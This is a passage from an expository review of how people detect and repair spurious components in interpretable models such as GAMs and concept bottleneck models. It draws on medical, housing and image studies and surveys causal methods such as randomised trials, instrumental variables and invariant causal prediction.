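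The two rankings broadly agreed. For three of the twelve rules with the largest differences, the researchers traced the disagreement to the miscoded coma scores and filled-in oxygen values in the data. For six others, they attributed it to the clinicians overestimating the danger of old age in patients otherwise in fair condition, and underestimating the danger of high urea nitrogen or bilirubin, a waste product that the liver normally clears. The last three rules concerned patients with low coma scores and slow heart rates. The researchers thought the clinicians had overestimated the risk here too, though the miscoding may be partly responsible, since these groups could include patients with a breathing tube.

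So a surprising component was at least as likely to reveal an expert's mistake as a flaw in the data. Even for old age, whether the component is wrong depends on how the model will be used. If intensive-care units admit only the healthier patients over 80, the data accurately describe patients in those units, but the clinicians may still be right about 80-year-olds in general.

In other cases the expert's caution looks justified. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) describes earlier work in which a program found a statistically significant rule linking the density and volume of calcium deposits in the breast to cancer. A radiologist had no such rule and considered it risky without more evidence. The radiologist's closest rule also required the deposits to be irregularly shaped. A later visual comparison showed that the program's rules would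 have classed some cancers as benign. This supports the radiologist's caution about the program but does not show that the calcium rule itself was at fault.

Experts may also agree about a curve and disagree about what to do with it. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans. The model's score rises as a borrower's debt goes from 0% to 3% of income, stays level until 8% and then falls. Five of the data scientists thought the low score for people with almost no debt made sense, because such people have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised it anyway, one to make the curve run in a single direction and the other to avoid penalising people for having no debt. A third kept the rise and only smoothed out small bumps, and a fourth would not raise the score without asking finance experts.

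Some of the pressure to edit comes from the need to explain decisions. American lenders have to give applicants reasons, and two participants said this required them to remove counterintuitive patterns. Such edits make a model easier to defend to applicants, whether or not the pattern was spurious. One participant worried about abuse: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

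### Deleting, redrawing and constraining

The simplest remedy is to delete the suspect component. In the pneumonia GAM, Caruana and colleagues shifted every curve so that it averages zero over the training patients, so a reviewer can remove a curve without biasing the predictions overall. Wang and colleagues removed the asthma component, so that the model gives asthmatics an average risk, and called this a conservative edit that might need further adjustment.

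A reviewer who sets a component to zero is still assuming that its input makes no difference once the others are known. In the first invented hospital, the prediction for asthmatics would then be 11%, still far below the 20% death rate among those sent home.

Caruana and colleagues also suggest that an expert could redraw the asthma component so that it raises the risk, but it is hard to know how high to draw it. The correct value for the invented hospital is +0.70, and we know this only because we made up the death rate without intensive care.

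Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a program that lets people without programming skills reshape a model's curves. It records every edit and shows how each one changes accuracy and which patients it affects. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk drops after age 100 to about the level of someone 30 years younger. The physicians feared that this would deprive very old patients of care, so the team levelled the curve. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample, disproportionately women. The model then misclassified two more survivors as deaths, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004.

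Such feedback can reveal a clumsy edit but cannot confirm that an edit is correct, because the sample patients received the same care as the training patients. A coefficient that correctly reflected the risk of sending asthmatics home would look like a serious error when checked against the sample patients' records.

A reviewer who knows only the direction of an effect can constrain the curve to run that way. To make a curve rise, GAM Changer uses isotonic regression, which finds the rising curve closest to the original. If fⱼ is the original score in interval j and nⱼ the number of patients there, it chooses new scores gⱼ that minimise

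Σⱼ nⱼ · (gⱼ − fⱼ)², subject to g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ g₃ ≤ …

If the scores are 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 and 1.1, with 100 patients at 0.9 and 300 at 0.7, the second and third scores are in the wrong order. Both become their weighted average, (100 × 0.9 + 300 × 0.7)/400 = 0.75, and the others stay the same.

This constraint changes less than drawing a straight line would. In the sepsis model, risk is level across a range of moderately fast breathing rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who probably don't need treatment for sepsis. The constraint preserves this plateau, which a straight line would erase. But it removes only reversals, so a slope that is too shallow stays too shallow. It also turns the invented hospital's asthma component into a flat line, which is the same as deleting it.

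Adding a missing variable can do more, because it separates influences that a single coefficient combines, as intensive care did in the invented hospital. Gennatas and colleagues used a later version of the database to identify patients with a breathing tube and so separate the two groups with low coma scores. But a reviewer needs to place the new variable on the causal graph before adding it, because it may be a mediator or a collider, as BMI is in the study of birth weight.

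### When other inputs take over

A reviewer may also drop the suspect input and retrain the model, but the retrained model can pick up the same association through a correlated input. Suppose that a tenth of the patients in the first invented hospital have asthma, and that 80% of asthmatics wheeze, compared with 5% of other patients. Wheezing itself does not affect who dies. A logistic regression on both inputs gives asthma a coefficient of −0.54 and wheezing a coefficient of zero.

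If the reviewer removes asthma and refits the model, wheezing takes its place. Of the patients who wheeze, 64% are asthmatics, and the group's death rate is

0.64 × 6.7% + 0.36 × 11% = 8.2%

Among patients who don't wheeze it is 10.9%, so wheezing gets a coefficient of −0.31. The new model again predicts lower risk for most asthmatics, and also for some patients who wheeze for other reasons. The real pneumonia data include wheezing and chronic lung disease as inputs, so something similar could happen there.

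Setting the asthma coefficient to zero without refitting would avoid the problem in this example, because the first model attributed the whole association to asthma. But many fitting methods divide an association among correlated inputs, so deleting one component leaves the shares assigned to the other inputs in the model.

Caruana and colleagues mention two other ways to retrain the model. One is to leave asthmatics out of the training data, so the model learns nothing about them directly. The other is to record every asthmatic as having died, to reflect the care they received, but the researchers point out that this confuses care with death.

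Removing many components can also reduce accuracy. Gennatas and colleagues removed rules in stages, starting with those where the clinicians' assessments differed most from the data. Accuracy fell on the original records but improved on a recoded version of them and on new patients from the following four years, probably because some of the discarded rules had depended on how the hospital recorded values. When only the 53 rules with the smallest differences remained, accuracy also dropped on the recoded records and the new patients.

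### Removal and retraining in image models

Concept bottleneck models make the problem of takeover easy to see. These models score an image for readable concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", then combine the scores, typically with a linear formula. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) tested what happens when people remove concepts they consider spurious.

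The Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 training images of birds, in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. The MetaShift dataset has 2,738 images of cats and dogs, in which the animal is associated with an indoor or outdoor scene. For each dataset, the researchers trained one model whose concepts are patches of images and one whose concepts are words. Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts that seemed spurious. The researchers mainly measured accuracy on the group of images where a model does worst, such as waterbirds on land.

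Enouen and Galhotra's own method, CBDebug, changes the training data before retraining. It first scores every training image for the concepts that the reviewer marked. It then makes a second dataset by shuffling the labels, which breaks any link between the labels and those concepts, and trains a classifier to tell shuffled pairs from real ones. If η is the classifier's estimate that a pair is shuffled, the image gets the weight

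u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose half the birds are waterbirds and 90% of all birds appear against their usual background. Waterbirds on water make up 45% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so each such image gets a weight of 25/45, or 0.56. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so each gets a weight of 25/5, or 5. After weighting, the background no longer helps predict the bird. CBDebug also adds pieces of the unwanted concepts to images with low weights, so a waterbird on a lake may get a patch of bamboo.

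The table gives the accuracy in the worst group, in percent, averaged over the sessions.

| Method | Waterbirds, patches | MetaShift, patches | Waterbirds, words | MetaShift, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Removal only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Removal and CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

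Removal alone helped the patch models slightly but made the word models worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this was because the word models used only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for the patch models, and had relied on the background at the expense of useful concepts. After reviewers removed concepts such as "beach" and "forest", ordinary retraining led the word model for Waterbirds to use new background concepts, "water" and "bamboo". With CBDebug, its top concepts were parts and colours of birds.

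The improvement is clear on average, but results for the word models varied widely. The 51.9 has a standard deviation of 16.2, and weighting without the added images scored slightly higher on that dataset (55.6). Reviewers working on the same model agreed on 97.9% of the patches for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift, but on only 51.4% and 44.8% of the word concepts.

The reviewers' task was also easier than a doctor's. The datasets have known spurious cues, and a reviewer can tell a bird from its background without training in ornithology. Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge that inaccurate feedback can undo the gains. If a reviewer marked a real sign of a waterbird as spurious, the weighting would suppress it as effectively as it suppresses a spurious one.

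In the invented hospital, the same weighting would stop the model from using wheezing as a proxy for asthma, because asthmatics and other patients would have equal death rates in the weighted data. But the model would then treat asthma as harmless, because weighting removes the association between asthma and death without supplying the death rate of asthmatics without intensive care.

### Training on a causal graph

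A reviewer can supply causal knowledge before training instead of repairing a finished model. Zapata Gonzalez did this with a causal graph of the simulated factory described earlier, where the number of workers has no effect on energy use. Each variable that has causes in the graph gets its own readable model, whose only inputs are that variable's direct causes. To estimate the effect of a new batch size, the user sets that value and passes the predictions along the graph's arrows.

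The most readable model in the study was also the most misleading about the factory. Without the graph, symbolic regression produced a short equation that predicted energy from productivity and the number of workers but left out batch size. On new batches from the unchanged factory, its total error was 0.75% of the energy consumed. But when Zapata Gonzalez set every batch to 300 units, the equation's predictions could not change, and the error was 42%. With the graph, symbolic regression recovered nearly all the terms of the true equation, and its errors on the same two tests were 0.14% and 0.34%.

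A correct graph does not make up for an unsuitable type of model. For linear regression, using the correct graph reduced the error after the change in batch size from 41% to 6.2%. But it raised the forecasting error from 0.74% to 9.5%, probably because the number of workers had helped compensate for curves that a straight line cannot fit.

The advantage was smaller on four other simulated datasets with known graphs and four to nine variables. The median forecasting error of the GAMs was 24.3% without the graph and 25.0% with it. Their median error in estimating the effects of interventions fell from 112% without the graph to 105% with it. Always predicting zero would score 100% on this measure, so even with the graph these estimates were not good enough to act on.

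All these models received the correct graph, and Zapata Gonzalez calls the lack of any test with a wrong graph an important limitation. In an invented example, a factory always assigns one worker to every ten units, and each unit takes 2 kilowatt-hours of energy, whoever makes it. If a reviewer draws arrows from batch size to workers and from workers to energy, but none from batch size to energy, the model learns to attribute 20 kilowatt-hours to each worker.

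This model forecasts perfectly. It also gives the right answer for a batch of 300 units, predicting 30 workers and therefore 600 kilowatt-hours. But it predicts that adding five workers without changing the batch size would increase energy use by 100 kilowatt-hours, when the true effect is zero. A model with the wrong graph can therefore predict the effect of one intervention correctly and still be wrong about another.

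Zapata Gonzalez argues that uncertainty about the graph is no reason to do without one, because developers and managers rely on causal assumptions anyway and a graph lets others examine them. This is a good argument for drawing the graph but a weaker one for trusting the resulting curves. A model trained on the wrong graph can look just as simple and orderly as one trained on the right graph, and readers may question it less if they know it is "causal".

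## How well people find spurious components by inspection

Deleting, redrawing or constraining a component helps only if the reviewer has picked a spurious one. Two rates measure how well a reviewer chooses. The hit rate is the share of spurious components rejected, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound components rejected. In the earlier example of a model with 50 components, the reviewer removed 4 of the 10 spurious ones and 6 of the 40 sound ones, giving a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 15%.

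The most direct test would be to plant spurious components in a transparent predictor and ask people to find them. The experiments on transparent models described below instead measured whether users corrected a model's bad predictions, or whether doctors understood a set of curves and agreed about them. Researchers have planted spurious signals in opaque image models, but participants in those studies saw an explanation of the model rather than the model itself.

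Earlier studies summarized by Kaur et al. (2024) found that laypeople and machine-learning practitioners misused and over-trusted interpretability tools, and could not judge the data or the model accurately even with the extra information these tools gave them.

### The case for visible components

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use transparent predictors instead of explaining black boxes. A reviewer who notices something odd in a transparent predictor can be sure that it is part of the model, whereas an oddity in an explanation of a black box may not be, because the explanation only imitates the model.

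Caruana and colleagues write that in fields such as healthcare, it matters that people can "understand, validate, edit, and trust" a model. Their best example is the Pittsburgh project, where only the readable models allowed anyone to see the asthma pattern and ask the doctors about it. On this view, people can at least question a visible component, even though it may still be wrong.

The same project shows why it is hard to generalise from such successes. The researchers in the 1990s noticed the asthma pattern but missed two similar patterns that the 2015 GAM revealed, and nobody knows how many others both teams missed. Reported successes cannot show what fraction of spurious components people find, because they leave out the ones that everyone missed.

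### House prices and a coefficient for bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same prediction. Some also saw the model's coefficients (the clear model), and others did not (the black box). In the first three experiments, the model used either all eight facts or only the floor area and the number of bathrooms.

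One component of the model fails for unusual apartments. It adds $350,000 for each bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms there are. The researchers therefore invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the predicted price. Participants with the clear model could see this coefficient on the screen.

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Correction of the inflated price |
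|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with the clear model |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled to the US median | Worse with the clear model |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants gave their own estimates before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some participants got a warning about unusual apartments | Worse with the clear model if there was no warning; no significant difference if there was |

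Participants with the clear two-input model were the best at predicting its output, so they had understood its rule. Their own price estimates were still closer to the inflated price than those of people who could not see the rule. Similarly, for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model made better estimates than people with one, and the clear model led to larger errors than the black box. But for ordinary apartments, either kind of model improved the estimates.

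Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the display overloaded participants, who may have been too busy with the coefficients to notice that the apartment was strange. Anchoring may also have contributed. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those with the clear model guessed accurately, which meant writing down a figure that was much too high. The fourth experiment dropped this step, and the clear model still did harm when participants got no warning, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation.

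Participants who saw the warning in the fourth experiment read that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and were asked to take this into account. The warning moved estimates further below the model's price and largely removed the clear model's disadvantage. The disadvantage disappeared completely for the three-bathroom apartment from the earlier experiments. For an even stranger 350-square-foot apartment, a small difference remained that could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

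These participants used the model to price apartments, and nobody asked them whether its coefficients made sense. The researchers themselves acted most like reviewers. They write that they could easily see from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the test. This was a successful inspection of the kind Caruana has in mind, by people who had time and were looking for a weakness.

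The eight-input model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which compensates for the overlap between that input and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that some participants mistook the negative coefficient for an error and trusted the model less.

### Twelve doctors and eight curves

A study of doctors comes closer to a real review. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, trained a GAM with pairwise interactions on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay. Twelve doctors from the anaesthesiology and intensive-care department of a German university hospital watched a ten-minute introduction and then examined eight of the model's curves and surfaces. A team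 that included two doctors had chosen four that follow medical knowledge and four that contradict it.

For each curve or surface, the doctors read off values, judged statements about its shape, and said whether they would include it in the model. One statement was that a breathing rate of 35 a minute carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. The doctors judged 83% of the statements correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so someone who knew about two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same. Specialists did better (89%) than doctors still in training (78%). The typical doctor felt "certain" of having understood. Hegselmann and colleagues count this confidence in the model's favour, but infer from the number of wrong answers that doctors may overestimate their understanding.

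The doctors hardly agreed about which curves to include. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all raters agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance, was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10).

A rough calculation shows how little room this leaves for accurate review. Suppose that doctors reject the curves that contradict medical knowledge at a rate h and the others at a rate f. If half of all their verdicts are rejections, then alpha is about

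α = (h − f)²

An alpha of 0.01 means a gap of ten percentage points, such as 55% against 45%. Even at the top of the confidence interval, 0.10, the gap is only about 66% against 34%, and it is smaller if rejections are not half of the verdicts. If the team's classification were correct, the two percentages would be the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and the best estimate would be only slightly better than tossing a coin.

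But the team's classification does not show which components are spurious, because a curve can contradict medical knowledge and still be sound for predicting deaths in hospital, as the asthma component is for planning staff. In the questionnaire, the team asked doctors whether they would include each curve "for in-hospital mortality prediction", but did not name a decision that would depend on the prediction. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement, and they attribute it to the doctors' different standards. Some doctors included most of the curves and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others accepted only curves that matched their medical knowledge. The doctors may therefore have disagreed partly because the question did not specify a decision.

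To keep the task simple, the researchers also did not show the doctors confidence intervals or plots of how many patients lie behind each part of a curve, both of which a careful reviewer would want. Even the team that prepared the study found it hard to decide whether some surfaces agreed with medical knowledge. Some components also made little sense alone, such as the curve for the total Glasgow Coma Scale score and the separate curves for the scores that make up the total, which a reader has to interpret as a group.

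Doctors could not have inspected the most accurate version of the model. With 714 inputs, it ranked patients better than the version the study used (0.872 against 0.850), but it had 714 curves and 254,540 surfaces. At one minute each, reading them would take more than 4,000 hours. The version the study used had 34 curves and 34 surfaces, so keeping the review feasible meant accepting slightly lower accuracy.

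### When the algorithm hides the pattern

A reviewer can question only what the display shows, which depends partly on the algorithm used to fit the model. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) notes that when the components of an additive model are correlated, the prediction can be divided among them in more than one way.

Suppose the invented hospital records asthma twice, as a diagnosis and as a prescription for an inhaler, and the two always agree. A model could give the diagnosis a coefficient of −0.54 and the prescription zero, or the reverse, or −0.27 to each. All three versions make identical predictions. A reviewer who sees −0.54 beside "asthma" will probably ask why, but one who sees it beside "inhaler" may conclude that inhalers protect patients and move on.

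Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found differences of this kind in real data. They fitted nine kinds of GAM to ten datasets, one of which records whether 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended. A standard Explainable Boosting Machine cycles through the inputs, so each can account for some of what the others have not explained. Chang and colleagues also built a "best-first" version, which at each step uses the input that reduces the error most. The two versions ranked the defendants almost equally well (0.743 for the standard and 0.745 for the best-first). But race has a visible effect in the standard version and little or none in the best-first one, because stronger inputs that correlate with race have taken over its contribution.

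The nearly flat curve is accurate, since the best-first model hardly uses race directly. But it can mislead a reviewer who is looking for racial bias and checks only the curve labelled "race". Chang and colleagues add that models which rely mainly on a few inputs can predict poorly for small groups. In the Florida data, the best-first version's prediction error was 6.5% higher for Asian defendants but only 0.5% higher overall. However, there were only 31 Asian defendants, and for the 11 Native American defendants the best-first version did better. Census data on income give firmer support. There, the error was 19% higher for the smallest racial group, which had 271 people, and 5% higher overall.

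The shape of a curve also varies with the algorithm. Chang and colleagues used the MIMIC-II records, in which missing blood-oxygen ratios had been filled in with the average, about 332. They compared the Explainable Boosting Machine with splines, which are smooth curves, and with the fused lasso, which penalises differences between neighbouring values and so favours flat stretches.

| | Boosting Machine | Splines | Fused lasso |
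|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in ranking patients | 0.834 | 0.828 | 0.834 |
| Oxygen ratio at 332 | Sharp drop in risk | No sharp drop, but a distorted curve from 300 to 600 | Sharp drop in risk |
| Systolic blood pressure near 175, 200 and 225 | Three dips | No dips | No dips |

A reviewer with the spline model would have no reason to ask about the value 332, so they would be unlikely to discover the filled-in data. The small difference in accuracy does not indicate what is missing.

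Chang and colleagues recommend GAMs made of decision trees, such as the Boosting Machine, partly because they reveal such features. But these models can also produce features that are not there. In a further test, the researchers kept the real patients and generated new outcomes from curves they had chosen. When the true blood-pressure curve was smooth, the tree-based models still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, which are two of the three places where the Boosting Machine dips on the real outcomes. Chang and colleagues attribute the real dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those pressures, but their simulation suggests that the algorithm could have produced some of them. Before looking for a medical explanation, it therefore helps to check whether a jump fits the outcomes better than a ramp, as Lengerich and colleagues did.

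Decision trees small enough for a person to read in full are also unstable. In *Can Causality Cure Confusion Caused By Correlation (in Software Analytics)?*, Rayegan and Menzies (2026) trained four small trees on the same data about software projects, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The trees differed markedly in structure and in which inputs they used. This may be partly because the program learns from a small selection of the cases. Rayegan and Menzies also plan to ask software experts which inputs directly affect which outcomes, and to measure whether the experts' judgements are more stable than the trees.

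Fitting models with several algorithms and comparing their curves would reveal many of these differences, but reviewers would have more curves to read. Some components are less sensitive to the choice of algorithm. When Lengerich and colleagues varied the algorithm, the estimate for asthma hardly changed, so a reviewer would probably have seen the asthma pattern whichever GAM the hospital used.

### Planted signals in opaque models

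Researchers have tested how well people find faults planted in opaque models. For *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on altered images. In one set of hand X-rays, they added a hospital's tag to every image of a child in the pre-puberty group, so that a network could recognise the group by the tag. Other networks learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The researchers checked for this reliance by adding the signal to new images. They called a network defective if the signal switched more than 85% of the images to the category paired with it, and normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

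In their user study, 200 people judged networks that identify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One group saw only the predictions. The others also saw one of three explanations: heat maps of the pixels that affect the output most, scores for how strongly the network responds to concepts that a person has named, or the training images with the most influence on a prediction. The researchers warned only some participants that the network might rely on a spurious signal. Everyone rated whether they would recommend the network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

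| What participants saw | Normal, no warning | Defective, no warning | Normal, warning | Defective, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that received a warning and saw concept scores rejected the defective network, with a median of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations are of little use for finding a signal the user does not already suspect.

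Among people who saw concept scores, the warning also lowered the median for the normal network by one point, from 4 to 3, so it stayed one point ahead of the defective network. The warning seems to have made these participants more suspicious of both networks without clearly making them better at telling the two apart. However, medians on a five-point scale are coarse and don't show how many people found the signal.

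The heat maps also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the planted tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For networks that identify dog breeds, the maps of defective networks scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the method, and the maps of normal networks, which ignore the tag, scored between 0.73 and 0.81. A user who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not have concluded that the network relied on it.

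As Rudin argues, a transparent predictor avoids this last problem. If the tag were an input with a coefficient of zero, the reader would know that the model did not use it directly. A transparent model also lists all its inputs, so the reader would not have to think of the tag before testing for it, as users of concept scores must.

The harder step with a transparent model is judging whether a component is spurious after seeing that the model uses it. Anyone who learns that a network uses a hospital's tag to judge a child's age knows that something is wrong, but learning that a model uses asthma or the blood-oxygen ratio does not settle whether that use is a problem. The image experiments measure how well people discover that a model relies on something, so they cannot supply a hit rate for reviewers who already know this and have to judge whether it is a problem. Their result about warnings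 may still apply, since a reviewer of any model can become more suspicious without getting better at telling spurious components from valid ones.

### Attention and knowledge

A reviewer can miss a spurious component through inattention, or because they look at it but don't know enough to recognise what is wrong. One way to tell which happened is to point at the fault and see whether the reviewer then recognises it.

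Participants in the apartment study already knew that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is peculiar, and a sentence on the screen pointing this out was enough to make them use that knowledge. A similar prompt would not have helped the German doctors much. They had examined every curve and answered several questions about each before deciding whether to include it, and they still disagreed. They lacked a shared standard and, probably, facts about the data and the intended use.

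Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest three remedies for overload. A program could warn users about unusual cases, users could make their own estimate before seeing the model's, and the program could hide the coefficients until someone asks for them. Warnings about unusual cases would do little against a spurious component, because it also affects ordinary cases. If a tenth of pneumonia patients have asthma, the program will not flag a patient with asthma as unusual.

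A more promising approach is for people to make their own estimate before seeing the model's. A doctor who has rated an asthmatic as high-risk will notice when the model disagrees. But this approach cannot expose a spurious component that looks plausible, such as the blood-oxygen ratio, because the doctor and the model reach the same answer for different reasons.

The experiments support a narrower case for transparency, which is that making a component visible lets people question it, but someone must still have the task of doing so. People usefully questioned visible components in Pittsburgh, in the work on the 2015 GAM and in the design of the apartment study. In each case they were building or testing the model, had time to study it, and knew the subject or could ask someone who did. The participants who only used the apartment model could see the faulty coefficient but mostly did not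 question it.

More attention alone also has a limited effect. Suppose the reviewer of the 50-component model has time to examine only half of the components, chosen at random. On average, they will remove 2 of the 10 spurious components and 3 of the 40 sound ones. Examining all 50 doubles these figures to 4 and 6, so three out of every five components removed are still sound. To improve that ratio, the reviewer needs to know more about where the data came from and how people will use the model.

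## What further data can settle, and which assumptions it needs

A reviewer can answer some open questions with new data. Different questions need different kinds of data, and each answer depends on at least one assumption that does not come from the data.

### Randomised experiments

In the invented hospital, the reviewer needs to know how many asthmatics would die without intensive care. A randomised trial would randomly assign some asthmatics to intensive care and others to an ordinary ward, and compare their death rates. If the true rates are 6% with intensive care and 20% without, a trial with about 90 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

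Because the trial assigns patients at random, the groups can differ only by chance, even in ways nobody has thought to measure, so nobody has to list the confounders. But the reviewer still has to assume that the patients and care in the trial resemble those in the deployment setting. A trial on an ordinary ward would not show what happens to asthmatics at home, and the Pittsburgh researchers ruled out a trial comparing hospital with home as unethical. A trial limited to patients whose doctors are unsure where to treat them might be acceptable, but its results would apply only to such patients.

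Even a small amount of experimental data can help train a model. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) simulated data in which one property, A, influences another, B, and trained neural networks to predict both. A network could wrongly use signs of B to predict A. To break the link, they set B independently of A in a small part of the data. When the task was easy, 1% of such experimental data was enough for the network to learn the right rule, if training kept it in separate batches from the rest. Harder tasks needed more. In some tasks, as is usual in medicine, even the right signs could not predict A perfectly. In those tasks, large networks were especially likely to use the wrong signs if experimental data were scarce.

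### Natural experiments

Chance circumstances can sometimes partly substitute for random assignment. *Benefits of ICU admission in critically ill patients* describes an instrument as a variable that leads similar patients to receive different treatment for arbitrary reasons and has no direct effect on the outcome.

*Intensive care unit versus high-dependency care unit for mechanically ventilated patients* used distance as an instrument for 14,859 pneumonia patients on ventilators. A high-dependency unit provides a level of care between an ordinary ward and intensive care. Of the patients who lived nearer to a hospital that used intensive care a lot, 69% went there on the day of admission, compared with 34% of the others. The simplest version of the calculation is

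effect of treatment = difference in death rates / difference in the share treated

where both differences are between people who live near and far. The study used a more refined version and estimated that intensive care lowered deaths in hospital within 30 days by 10.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 14.3). Methods that adjusted only for recorded differences between patients gave about 7 points.

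The estimate assumes that distance affects survival only through the type of unit. Although the two groups of patients were similar, their hospitals differed. Suppose the hospitals with more intensive care also had better staff, and the better staff alone lowered the death rate among nearby patients by one percentage point. The estimate divides the difference in death rates by the difference in treatment, about 0.35, so that one point would become an error of almost three points.

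Other studies are less clear. *Benefits of ICU admission* used the physician's specialisation as an instrument for 8,201 patients considered for intensive care, and found no significant effect. *Critical care access and outcomes in residents of inpatient-care catchment areas* compared critically ill people in Japan who lived in areas with and without intensive care units. Those in areas without a unit were 11 percentage points less likely to receive intensive care. Their death rate was lower before adjustment (22.7% against 23.3%) but about one percentage point higher after it, so the direction of the result depends on the adjustment.

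The study of ventilated patients supports one part of the Pittsburgh doctors' explanation, that intensive care saves people with pneumonia. It does not show that asthmatics in the 1980s received more of that care. Patients on ventilators are also much sicker than anyone a hospital would consider sending home.

### Invariant causal prediction

Data from several environments can help without a lottery or an instrument. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the idea that a model of an outcome's direct causes should predict equally well when conditions change. Their method, invariant causal prediction, takes the inputs, the outcome and a label for each record's environment. In outline, it works as follows:

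1. List every subset of the inputs, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, fit a model in every environment and test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same.
3. Discard the subsets that fail.
4. Report the inputs that appear in every remaining subset.

If the assumptions hold, the set of direct causes passes the test with high probability. When it does, any input that appears in every passing subset must be one of those causes.

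In an invented example, bed rest increases clotting, and clotting increases the level of D-dimer in the blood. In suitable units, clotting equals bed rest plus noise, and the D-dimer reading equals clotting plus noise. In the first hospital, bed rest and both noise terms have a variance of 1. In the second, the variance of bed rest is 3, and a poorer laboratory machine raises the variance of the D-dimer noise to 4.

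| Inputs in the model | First hospital | Second hospital | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error variance 2 | Error variance 4 | Fails |
| Bed rest | Coefficient 1, error variance 1 | Coefficient 1, error variance 1 | Passes |
| D-dimer | Coefficient 0.67, error variance 0.67 | Coefficient 0.5, error variance 2 | Fails |
| Both | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | Bed rest 0.8, D-dimer 0.2, error variance 0.8 | Fails |

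The method correctly returns bed rest. When fitted separately in each hospital, the model with both inputs is the most accurate, so D-dimer is still useful for forecasting.

If the hospitals differed only in their machines, the empty subset would also pass, because clotting would vary equally in both. No input would then appear in every passing subset, so the method would report no causes. An empty answer therefore means that the environments provided too little information, not that the outcome has no causes among the inputs. There can also be too many subsets to test. The pneumonia model's 46 inputs have about 70 trillion, so an analyst would have to narrow down the inputs first.

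The method assumes that no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its causes, and that those causes produce the outcome in the same way in every environment. The second assumption fails for the two invented hospitals with different numbers of intensive-care beds. Their asthma coefficients differ, so a model with asthma alone fails the test, and the method cannot report asthma as a cause even though it is one. Recording who received intensive care would solve the problem, given enough patients.

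The opposite mistake, passing a spurious component, is more dangerous. The Pittsburgh records came from 78 hospitals. If all of them treated asthmatics equally fast and aggressively, the negative asthma component would be the same everywhere and would pass the test. It would still be spurious for deciding whom to send home, because none of the environments includes that decision.

The *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) is favorable to the method but notes that analysts can seldom check the output of causal discovery using the data they have, so they may not know whether to trust it.

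### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful inputs. A photograph has only pixels, so a network has to learn features such as shape and colour for itself. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization for this situation in 2019. It looks for features on which a single final predictor works best in every environment at once. One way to write the quantity that training minimises is

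total error + λ · Σₖ (error of the shared predictor in environment k − error of a predictor refitted to environment k)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when a feature has the same relation to the outcome everywhere, because refitting brings no improvement, and it grows when the relation varies and refitting helps.

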